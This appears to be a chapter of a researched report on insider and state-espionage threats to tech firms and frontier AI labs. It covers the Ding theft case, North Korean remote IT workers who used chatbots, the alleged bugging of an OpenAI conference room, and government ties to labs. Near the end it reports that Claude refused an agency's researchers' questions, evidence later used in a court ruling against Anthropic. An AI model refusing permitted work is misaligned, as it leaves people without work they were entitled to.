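
Theft of trade secrets, unlike economic espionage, needs no connection with a foreign state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes this as the only difference between Ding's two sets of charges. The information must be a trade secret, which roughly means that it is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it, so Ding's lawyers stressed how many people at Google could open the files.

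| Offence | Required link to a foreign state | Maximum prison term per count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as an agent of a foreign government | The person agreed to its direction or control | 10 years | Abouammo convicted; appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 |
| Economic espionage | The person intended or knew that the theft would benefit it | 15 years | Jury convicted Ding; judge acquitted him |
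| Theft of trade secrets | None | 10 years | Ding convicted; he is appealing |

### Why theft doesn't prove direction by a state

Prosecutors could show that Abouammo had a paying Saudi contact who told him which accounts mattered, but they had only circumstantial evidence that he handed over any data. In Ding's case, they could show almost file by file what he copied, but could not identify anyone in the Chinese government who had asked him for it.

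A log of copied files looks much the same whether the employee wants to start a company, impress a future employer or supply an intelligence service. To tell these apart, an investigator needs evidence from outside the log, such as instructions, payments, or contact with someone who works for a state. Abouammo's case involved a dossier on the target, a look-up within days of a meeting, and then payment. Ding's known contacts were investors and business partners he had sought out himself. He also applied to the talent programme on his own initiative, to get funding for his business.

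Ding's acquittal means the judge found the evidence insufficient for a criminal conviction, which doesn't rule out a Chinese official's involvement. Prosecutors can also hold back intelligence they don't want to reveal in court, as they may have done with Theodore Hall. But nothing public suggests that this happened in Ding's case, and his behaviour is consistent with private ambition. He advertised his knowledge of Google's systems to investors, which an agent with a competent handler would have had good reason to avoid.

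Warnings about Chinese espionage at frontier labs cite Ding more often than any other insider. His case is weak evidence that Chinese intelligence has agents in the labs. It does support a warning about insider threats, because an engineer at one of the world's best-resourced companies copied confidential files for almost a year and kept his job.

Google's loss may have been much the same whether or not a state requested the theft. A state that openly offers money to people with valuable technical knowledge can benefit from a theft it never requested, and then there is no handler for counterintelligence to find. Watching foreign officials' contacts with staff might have exposed Abouammo in 2014, but it would probably have missed Ding until he applied for state funding, after he had finished copying.

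## North Korean workers hired under false identities

North Korea gets people who already work for the state hired at American companies under false identities. It has sent out thousands of IT workers to win remote jobs, and American prosecutors have described the results in detail. This scheme shows more fully than any other case how a state can place its own people in technology companies. Twitter and Google, by contrast, hired Abouammo and Ding under their real names, and the conduct that led to their trials came later.

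Most of these workers are there to earn wages, not to spy, because sanctions cut North Korea off from most legal ways of earning foreign money. An individual can earn up to $300,000 a year, and together they earn hundreds of millions for bodies such as the Ministry of Defence, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The government keeps an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of their wages. In October 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the head of a group of workers in Russia, who was responsible for making sure the workers met their earnings targets (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). Okta, which sells login and identity software, calls the known cases of espionage and extortion outliers.

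### How the scheme works

The worker is usually in China or Russia and applies using an American's stolen, bought or borrowed identity. He interviews by video. Once he is hired, the company sends a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper keeps it running so that he can control it from abroad while appearing to work from that address. Investigators call a home full of these machines a laptop farm. The helpers often pass on the wages as well.

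Companies have become better at spotting these applicants, and the scheme has changed in response. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes an advisory from that October in which the FBI warned that the workers now pay Americans to attend interviews and take drug tests for them, and look for people who are short of money. Some also hire freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the work. A company may therefore interview one person, hold a second person's documents and receive the work of a third.

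A borrowed identity can be more useful to an impostor than a stolen one. John Kurrle, a 62-year-old Virginian with a top secret security clearance, worked for a defence contractor in the summer of 2025. He pleaded guilty in October 2026 to a conspiracy in which he let foreigners apply for remote jobs under his name and a third person's, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026). The applications led to nine job offers. A background check on Kurrle would have found a real American whom the government had already investigated and cleared. Such a check covers the history attached to a name, so a company still has to confirm that the applicant really is that person.

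### The scale in court cases

The largest case in the table comes from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. The figures for Erick Prince and Matthew Knoot, who ran separate schemes, come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

| Case | US companies deceived | Money earned | Outcome for US helpers |
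|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 309 | $17 million | One woman sentenced |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Prince, New York | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | 18 months in prison |
| Knoot, Tennessee | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | 18 months in prison |
| Ohio indictments, 2026 | More than 70 | About $3 million | Charged, not convicted |

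These cases involve about 550 companies in total, if no company appears twice. Earnings were roughly $15,000 to $60,000 per company, well below a year's pay for an American software engineer, so many of the jobs were probably short, part-time or badly paid.

The Ohio charges became public in October 2026, a few weeks after the FBI searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices. Prosecutors first named an Ohio man, Trey Nolte, as a co-conspirator without charging him. A grand jury indicted him on 30 October, according to VOA's Korean-language report *북한 IT 노동자 위장취업 도운 미국인 기소*. The indictment alleges that he recruited and managed the other people helping the North Korean workers, kept at least 24 laptops at home, and sat some job interviews himself.

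Most of the people imprisoned have been helpers, some of whom earned very little. Knoot received $15,100, and the six American helpers in the New Jersey case shared nearly $700,000. Eight others charged in that case are still at large. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, was sentenced to 60 months in prison for selling stolen identities that workers used at 40 American companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

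Besides paying wages, each employer had to find out what the worker had accessed. The victim companies in Knoot's case spent over $500,000 auditing and repairing their systems, about twice what they had paid the worker. The people whose names the workers used were also harmed, because the tax authorities received false earnings records in their names.

Some workers also took data. In the New Jersey case, one worker got into the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024 he had access to technical data covered by American arms-export controls, and some of it was stolen. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) reports that dismissed workers have threatened to leak company data unless their employers paid, and that former managers and their families have received death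 threats.

Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators found. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) claims that nearly every Fortune 500 company has hired a North Korean IT worker, and that embarrassment and legal uncertainty keep the companies from disclosing it. Such silence is plausible, but it also makes it impossible to check how many companies have hired these workers.

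### How KnowBe4 found its new engineer

KnowBe4, a Florida firm that trains other companies' staff in security, published an account of hiring a North Korean worker as a principal software engineer for its internal AI team. It interviewed him by video four times, ran a background check and confirmed that he matched the photograph on his application, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024). It also checked his references. The man had stolen an American's identity and used AI tools to alter a stock photograph.

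TechTarget reported that on 15 July 2024, KnowBe4's security team noticed suspicious activity on the laptop it had sent the North Korean worker, which had begun loading malware as soon as he received it. When the team contacted him, he claimed he was following a guide to fix a slow router. They tried to get him on a video call, but he said he was unavailable and then stopped replying. The team isolated the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alert, according to TechSpot, and KnowBe4 shared its evidence with the FBI and the security firm Mandiant. KnowBe4 said he had gained no illegal access and taken no data, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Security firm experiencing nightmare after learning remote employee is North Korean hacker*.

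KnowBe4's monitoring worked very well, but it was malware that raised the alarm, not anything about the man's identity. Had he just done his job and collected his salary, there would have been no malware to notice. The 25-minute response shows how fast a prepared company can react to a crude attack, but it is a poor guide to how long a quiet employee would last. Knoot hosted laptops for a worker known to employers as "Andrew M." for about a year, until the FBI searched Knoot's home. The New Jersey scheme ran for more than three years.

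KnowBe4 then began requiring new staff in the United States to collect their laptops from a nearby UPS shop and show photo identification, according to Dark Reading's *Security firm Accidentally Hires North Korean Hacker, Did Not KnowBe4*. This makes a stolen identity harder to use, but it would do less against someone like Kurrle, who lent his identity and could show his own identification.

### What AI developers have seen

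AI companies also have evidence, because some of the workers use their chatbots. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a large number of accounts that North Korean operatives used to get and keep remote jobs. The operatives used the company's Claude models to write career histories, tailor applications and help during coding tests. About 80 per cent of the use appeared to come from people who already had jobs. By type of task, 61 per cent was front-end development (building the parts of a website that users see) and 10 per cent was interview preparation.

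Anthropic concluded that the North Korean workers could not write code, fix faults or even communicate professionally without Claude. In one of its simulated examples, a user asks what a colleague meant by a cheerful message about the season's first picnic. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send, but Anthropic argues that AI has removed that limit.

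Anthropic studied accounts that relied on its model, so it would have been less likely to notice a skilled worker who rarely needed help. Its evidence still shows that some people with weak skills were doing paid technical work, which undermines the idea that a job interview and a few months of acceptable output prove competence.

OpenAI (2025) also banned accounts that had prepared material for what looked like fraudulent job applications. The behaviour matched schemes that others had linked to North Korea, but OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. It gave the same caveat in its February 2025 case study.

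Neither company said these people had applied to work at its own offices. The closest known attempts were at three companies that are not frontier labs. In June 2025 a suspected North Korean operative applied to be a remote AI architect at Nisos, a security firm that investigates job applicants for its clients. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describes how staff checked his background, asked him pointed interview questions and then turned him down. KnowBe4's engineer was supposed to join an AI team, and the Californian contractor builds AI products.

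There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a frontier lab hiring one of these workers. But prosecutors rarely name the victim companies in their announcements, so an unnamed victim could be a lab or one of its suppliers.

### What would be different at a frontier lab

North Korea's scheme depends on placing many workers. If an employer dismisses one, he can apply elsewhere under another name, and the regime loses a few weeks' wages. An intelligence service that wanted a lab's research would need the right person in the right post, perhaps for years. It could be far more patient than North Korea, but it would lose much more from a single failure.

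The scale of the scheme also helps investigators. Two dozen laptops from different employers at one address are hard to explain, and CrowdStrike, a security firm that worked with the FBI, saw the same disguised device used in several jobs. One researcher in one job would leave no such pattern. The number of North Korean workers that companies have caught is therefore weak evidence of how likely they are to catch a placed scientist.

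The biggest obstacle is in-person work. In a remote job, one person can appear on camera, another can supply the identity documents and a third can do the work. Someone who comes to the office every day has to be the person who attended the interview, and has to answer colleagues' questions without help from abroad. They are also within reach of the police, unlike a worker in China. An intelligence service could not solve these problems by paying more helpers.

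Publications and references for a senior research post are nearly as hard to fake. Papers have co-authors, and the people hiring often know the supervisors and former colleagues a candidate names. KnowBe4 checked its candidate's references and still hired him, but a stranger's reference for a software engineer is much easier to fake than a reputation in a small field.

An intelligence service could meet all these requirements with a real scientist working under their own name, as Klaus Fuchs did. The scientist would have to hide only their tie to the service, which no identity check would find. But the service would have to wait years for the scientist to build a career, then hope that the lab made an offer and the scientist stayed loyal. Recruiting someone who already worked at the lab would usually be easier.

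American sanctions bar companies from hiring people in North Korea, which makes it hard for the country to place workers in AI labs under their real names. A country that sends many students and engineers abroad does not face the same barrier and could do this, though that is no reason to suspect any particular student or engineer.

The North Korean cases are a closer match for a lab's remote and outsourced jobs than for its senior research posts. Prince used his own company to supply employers with "certified" IT workers, so those employers were relying on a supplier's checks as well as their own. A contractor who maintains internal software or handles user records may never publish a paper or visit the office. The worker at the Californian defence firm had access to export-controlled files for about ten weeks, and he needed no scientific reputation to get it. A lab's exposure depends on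 how many such jobs it has and what the people in them can access. Labs do not generally publish this information.

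## The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who worked at OpenAI in San Francisco. Unlike North Korea's workers, who hid their identities and stayed away from their employers' offices, he worked under his own name and had a genuine career. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in a conference room that the company's executives used. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or working for Saudi Arabia.

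### From hiring to arrest

Alfozan is 35 and had lived in the United States for 15 years. He studied computer science at MIT, worked at Meta from 2017 to 2022, and became a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device*, which relied partly on his LinkedIn profile. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 as an engineering lead. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* gives his pay as $385,000 a year, plus $2.2 million in equity when he started. He was the company's only Saudi employee, and the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian story based on Financial Times reporting.

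On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. According to Antena 3, they were carrying out a routine check. Prosecutors say Alfozan put the device there on about 28 September. They also say he altered the device so that no data passed between it and the television, and encrypted its memory card.

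OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it was designed to escape detection. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* identifies the board as a Seeed Xiao ESP32-S3, a cheap part popular with hobbyists. Customising it took some skill, but nothing reported about the hardware suggests an intelligence service built it.

Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized to attend meetings there, according to an FBI press release carried in The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*. Prosecutors later said OpenAI executives had met government officials in that room around the time of the installation.

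After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On 5 October Alfozan went in and appeared to look behind the television. At about the same time he left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened the bag and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder, according to Ynet's *סערה ב-OpenAI*.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI says it dismissed him that day. He was due to fly to Saudi Arabia three days later with his wife and baby son on one-way tickets. Ali Alzabarah had fled the day after Twitter questioned him, whereas OpenAI left Alfozan in his job until the FBI was ready to arrest him.

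Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. A grand jury indicted him for the same offence on 27 October. To convict him, prosecutors must prove that he deliberately recorded other people's conversations without permission, but not why he did it or for whom.

### How investigators linked him to the device

OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and that it then identified the employee who had planted it. The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* and Ynet both report this claim. The models may well have helped, for example by analysing the device or searching records, but outsiders cannot tell how much, and OpenAI has an interest in the story because it sells these models.

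The FBI's evidence against Alfozan can be judged without that claim. No footage shows anyone installing the device, because no camera covered the inside of the room at the time. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room about 12 times in the preceding month. That is suggestive for someone with no business there, but it would not identify him as the installer on its own.

The FBI alleges that before 28 September Alfozan repeatedly used a workplace productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, where senior leaders sat, and when the company was meeting outside partners. Between 24 and 30 September, someone also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous audio recorder, listen live and encrypt a memory card. The account shared several identifiers with Alfozan's own, and the FBI believes he was using it, according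 to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026).

Some of the prompts, from 27 and 28 September, contained the MAC address of the device that OpenAI later found. A MAC address is a number that identifies a particular piece of network hardware, so this is strong evidence that whoever used the account was working on that device and not a similar one. The second recorder, which was in a bag with Alfozan's identification, connects him to the same kind of equipment without relying on the chatbot account.

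The FBI did not name the chatbot in its published summary. If it was OpenAI's own, the company may have been able to search users' conversations for the device's address. Most employers do not have such records on their staff, let alone their staff's families. Without them, a company would have had only the device, some ambiguous footage and perhaps the bag as evidence.

### The Saudi contacts and the defence's answers

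In a memorandum of 18 October, prosecutors argued that the court should keep Alfozan in jail until his trial. They wrote that throughout 2025 and 2026 he had frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, most recently on 5 October. The royal told him about a new Saudi AI initiative and repeatedly tried to recruit him to it. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan answered "100", which signals full agreement, but said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, Hindustan Times reported.

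Prosecutors also say Alfozan repeatedly used Codex, an OpenAI tool, to look for information about the company's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. Ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, and Alfozan later tried to find internal messages about the meeting. In August and September he was in contact with people from the ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. According to Antena 3, Alswaha came to San Francisco in September and attended a round table that Alfozan hosted.

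Prosecutors also cited his family's travel as part of what looked like "considerable support from a foreign government". His wife and son flew out of the country on 10 October, the day after his arrest, on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought. Alfozan's lawyers replied that the official was his wife's brother-in-law and had not used military money, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI Explores Espionage Case Against Saudi OpenAI Suspect*. If so, a relative was helping a woman with a three-month-old baby whose husband had just been jailed, and the purchase is hardly evidence of foreign government support.

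According to KSAT's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026), the defence also said that Alfozan had bought the original one-way tickets more than two weeks before he allegedly planted the device, and that he and his wife planned to spend his paternity leave of about two months in Saudi Arabia. The defence added that he often booked one-way flights. He had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had an interview on 6 November for US citizenship, which his lawyers described as a long-held dream.

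The citizenship application is some evidence that he meant to come back, though it doesn't show what he intended to do with the recordings. Investigators also say they found notes suggesting he planned to retrieve the devices before leaving the company, which fits poorly with a plan to return. The timing of the ticket purchase looked more helpful to him in October than a month later, when prosecutors said they had found recordings from throughout September, so he may have bought the tickets after the first of those recordings.

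### From detention to release

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on 19 October because he saw a significant risk that Alfozan would not return to court. Alfozan had offered $1 million in assets as security, and the defence had offered backing from the Saudi consulate, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026). The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors reminded the court of Alzabarah's escape. Tse said that once Alfozan left, "there's no getting him back", according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

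After the hearing, a law-enforcement official said the FBI was considering an economic espionage charge. The official said the investigation focused on whether Alfozan had taken information to offer to the Saudi government, even if nobody there had recruited him. The official added that there might be no further charges.

In November the case came before Vince Chhabria, the judge who had thrown out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions in August. He questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless the government disclosed evidence that could support a more serious charge, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Later that month, prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence of espionage or trade-secret theft by Alfozan, or of his working as an agent for another country, according to the New York Times, as cited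 in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

Alfozan's lawyers cited this admission when they asked again for his release on 20 November. In their motion, they dismissed the idea that he had been an unregistered Saudi agent as "speculation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They said he had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had given investigators access to his phone. They described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

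Prosecutors answered on 23 November that their investigation was not finished. They had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings and conversations. Someone had sorted the files by date, renamed them by topic, transcribed some with AI, and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. His phone also held a photograph of what appeared to be a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

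Tse nevertheless ordered Alfozan's release the next day, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan had to put up $500,000 of a $1 million bond, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. Hindustan Times reports that the trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

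At the same hearing, the prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices and had certainly found trade-secret material on his computer. This seems to conflict with the earlier statement that prosecutors knew of no evidence that he had stolen any. They may have learned more in between, or they may have been distinguishing possession of such material from theft. In the filing of 23 November, they had written only that many of the recorded discussions involved "what may be trade secrets".

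By early December, prosecutors had asked a judge to send him back to jail, again citing his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported on 3 December that his lawyer had replied that he was complying fully with the terms of his release.

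### How quickly OpenAI noticed

OpenAI found the device within about two days of its alleged installation and had a suspect within a week, which is very fast. Alzabarah had allegedly been looking up accounts for six months before Twitter questioned him, and Google seems not to have noticed Ding's uploads for more than a year.

But the November filings suggest the recording had gone on longer. Prosecutors say Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and had more than 160 hours of audio in total. A device that spent two or three days behind a television cannot have captured all of that. Its memory card was also still inside it when OpenAI found it, and the chatbot questions about building a recorder date only from 24 September. So either he used another device for the earlier recordings, or he had used this one before. Investigators found photographs on his phone of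 at least one other hidden recorder and of electronic equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms.

If prosecutors are right, OpenAI found one device within days but missed about three weeks of recording. The routine check still worked, because it led to the computer that held the other files. OpenAI and the authorities said early on that there was no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. That may be correct, but it does not cover what executives said aloud, which could include research results and plans that a rival or a government would value.

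### Whom the recordings were for

The public evidence fits several explanations. Someone in the Saudi government may have asked Alfozan to record the meetings, or he may have planned to offer it the recordings unasked. He may have wanted inside knowledge for a job at a Saudi AI company or for his own investments. If he was a curious tinkerer, as his lawyers say, he may not have meant the recordings for anyone else. In October prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to enrich himself, to help a foreign government, "or both".

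Curiosity alone does not easily explain the careful filing, because someone who wanted to see whether a home-made recorder worked would not need to transcribe meetings and name the files by subject. But the filing, like the record of Ding's copying, does not show whom the material was for.

His contacts with Saudi officials are weaker evidence than they seem. He was the only Saudi at one of the world's best-known AI companies and hosted events for visitors from the kingdom, so he would probably have known the minister whether or not he was recording anything. The searches for internal messages about the ministry's visit are stronger evidence, because those messages would have shown what OpenAI privately thought of its Saudi counterparts. Saudi officials would have liked to know that, but so would an engineer hoping to work with them.

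The royal's messages are in one respect evidence against the employee having been recruited to spy from inside OpenAI, though prosecutors presented them as a sign of danger. An intelligence service with a source inside the company would normally want him to stay, but the royal kept asking when the employee would leave. The royal may have known nothing of an operation run by another part of the Saudi state. Still, the messages made public so far read like an attempt to hire the employee, and his answer about waiting for his stock to vest suggests he was thinking about money.

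Investigators have had Alfozan's computer and, according to his lawyer, access to his phone, so their failure to find evidence that Saudi Arabia directed him carries more weight than the lack of known agents at labs nobody has searched. In the Twitter case, investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between Ahmad Abouammo and his Saudi contact, but they traced $300,000 in payments. The reported evidence against Alfozan includes no instructions and no payment for recordings. Proof that someone in Saudi Arabia had opened the files on Dropbox would change the case considerably, but prosecutors have not publicly claimed to have any.

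The search could still miss instructions from an official, who can give them in person and leave nothing on a phone. The US government may also be holding back intercepted messages, as it did with Theodore Hall. Neither possibility is evidence against Alfozan, but either could prevent a criminal case from settling the question.

Senior officials talked about the case as espionage long before anyone had settled whether it was. When the FBI announced the arrest, its director, Kash Patel, called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why winning the race to superintelligence was a national security necessity. Even after Tse's remark, KQED called Alfozan an "alleged OpenAI spy" in a headline.

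Once OpenAI had good evidence of who had planted the device, it could dismiss him, search other rooms and call the FBI without knowing whom the recordings were for. The American government would need to know much more before it could accuse Saudi Arabia of infiltrating a lab. After two months of federal investigation, prosecutors could describe what they believe Alfozan recorded, how he built the device and how he labelled the files, but they had not identified anyone waiting to receive them.

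## Home governments' people and channels inside labs

In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas to run its corporate security. He had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, the agency that later arrested Alfozan, and neither he nor OpenAI hid his FBI career. American labs have many such open ties to the US government, which also has formal powers over them that no foreign service has. Whether the government would also want hidden people inside the labs depends partly on how much it already gets openly.

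### Former officials on boards and staff

OpenAI has recently hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff, according to a November 2026 Financial Times article summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The newspaper's source was a person familiar with each company's plans.

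The most senior appointments are public. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, who served twice as deputy director of the CIA.

Labs have an ordinary reason to hire former officials. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure existing staff. Few people have spent a career catching spies outside government, so a lab that wants that experience will mostly find it among former officials.

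For the same reason, a former official on the staff is very weak evidence of a continuing tie to an agency. Suppose that one lab in ten has a hidden tie, that all such labs employ former intelligence staff, and that nine in ten of the others do too. Learning that a particular lab employs them should raise the estimated chance of a hidden tie only from 10 to about 11 per cent. A famous former spy chief would also be an odd choice of agent, because colleagues would be careful around him from the first day. Evidence of a continuing tie would have to be more specific, such as instructions or payments from an agency, or reports to it, without the knowledge of the lab's management.

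Former officials make an informal channel easier to set up because they know whom to call at their old agency, and the person who answers already trusts them. They must also still protect the secrets they learned there, so they cannot fully answer a colleague's questions about their past work. Internal-risk staff, whether or not they are former officials, may learn through their investigations which colleagues have debts or relatives abroad. An intelligence service looking for people to recruit would value that information.

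### Contracts, clearances and the Army Reserve

Labs also sell to the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Some government work is secret, and employees who support a model on classified systems need security clearances. The government investigates them before granting clearance, and they promise not to reveal classified information to anyone without permission to hear it, even their own managers.

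Some of a lab's employees can therefore know things about its government work that most of its leaders do not. The students who took the CIA's oath were in a similar position, but a lab chose to take the contract and knows which of its staff hold clearances. Its users and most of its employees may not know about the contract or who holds clearances.

In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, to advise it on technology. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir; and Bob McGrew, who had earlier led research at OpenAI. Weil worked for a frontier lab and the American state at the same time. But the army announced the appointments, and advising it is not intelligence work. The obvious problem is a conflict of interest, because men whose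 companies sell technology were advising a possible customer.

### Memorandum 11

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security on 5 June 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to maintain "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reads this as an order to the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build such relationships with frontier AI companies. That reading is fair, although the memorandum's stated purpose is to get the newest models to national security staff without delay.

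Another clause could bring agencies further into the labs. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until early October to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. Under these partnerships, the agencies may share intelligence about threats, join in test attacks on AI systems, and help companies protect data centres and vet staff. This work would require regular contact with a lab's security team. The agencies have to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", so one lab could have separate contacts with several agencies.

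The memorandum also orders officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems. Lab employees are obvious candidates. The memorandum doesn't require the government to publish members' names, or members to tell their employers that they have joined.

As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

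The same document forbids the national security agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance but gives nobody a right to sue if they do. It also called for a classified annex by early September, so the public text contains only part of what the president told the agencies to do.

### The classified review of new models

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share certain new models with the government before release. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* describes the process. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and decide how capable it must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before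 other partners get it.

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but did not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent in edits. So these labs knew more about the rules than the public did.

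The Blaze (2026), a conservative outlet, relays leaked details from an Axios report based on three unnamed sources. The review reportedly covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, takes place in secure environments, and limits how developers' own staff can use the model during the 30 days. If the limits on staff are real, a lab that volunteers gives up some control over its own product for a month.

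Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked the administration how it judges whether a model is a national security risk, which agencies decide, and what a company can do if it disagrees. They warned that a "black-box" process could drive customers to foreign models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that the high price of American models was a bigger reason for customers to leave, but agreed that the government's unpredictability made things worse.

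The NSA learns from the review which model is coming, roughly when, and how dangerous it is in one important respect, which is much of what an intelligence service would otherwise need a source for. But the government sees only what the lab submits, so a model that a lab uses internally and never releases might not reach the reviewers. The tests also wouldn't reveal the research methods behind a model or executives' arguments about whether to release it.

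### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon showed how hard the government can push a lab without having anyone inside it. Anthropic had publicly insisted on contractual limits on how the government could use its models. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) traces the dispute to the company's refusal to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon stop its contractors from using the company's products in Pentagon work.

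Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California rejected one as "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The Washington case depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets agencies exclude suppliers who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Anthropic argued that the law covers only malicious manipulation, and Hegseth had not accused it of malice. The majority disagreed, but the dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority. Anthropic's model,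 Claude, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the company had told the Pentagon that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticizes the ruling. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version it supplies to agencies, ClaudeGov, once it was in use. But the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. The same reasoning could apply to any lab, since they all train and update their own models. The firm warns that the ruling invites harsher action against contractors the government dislikes.

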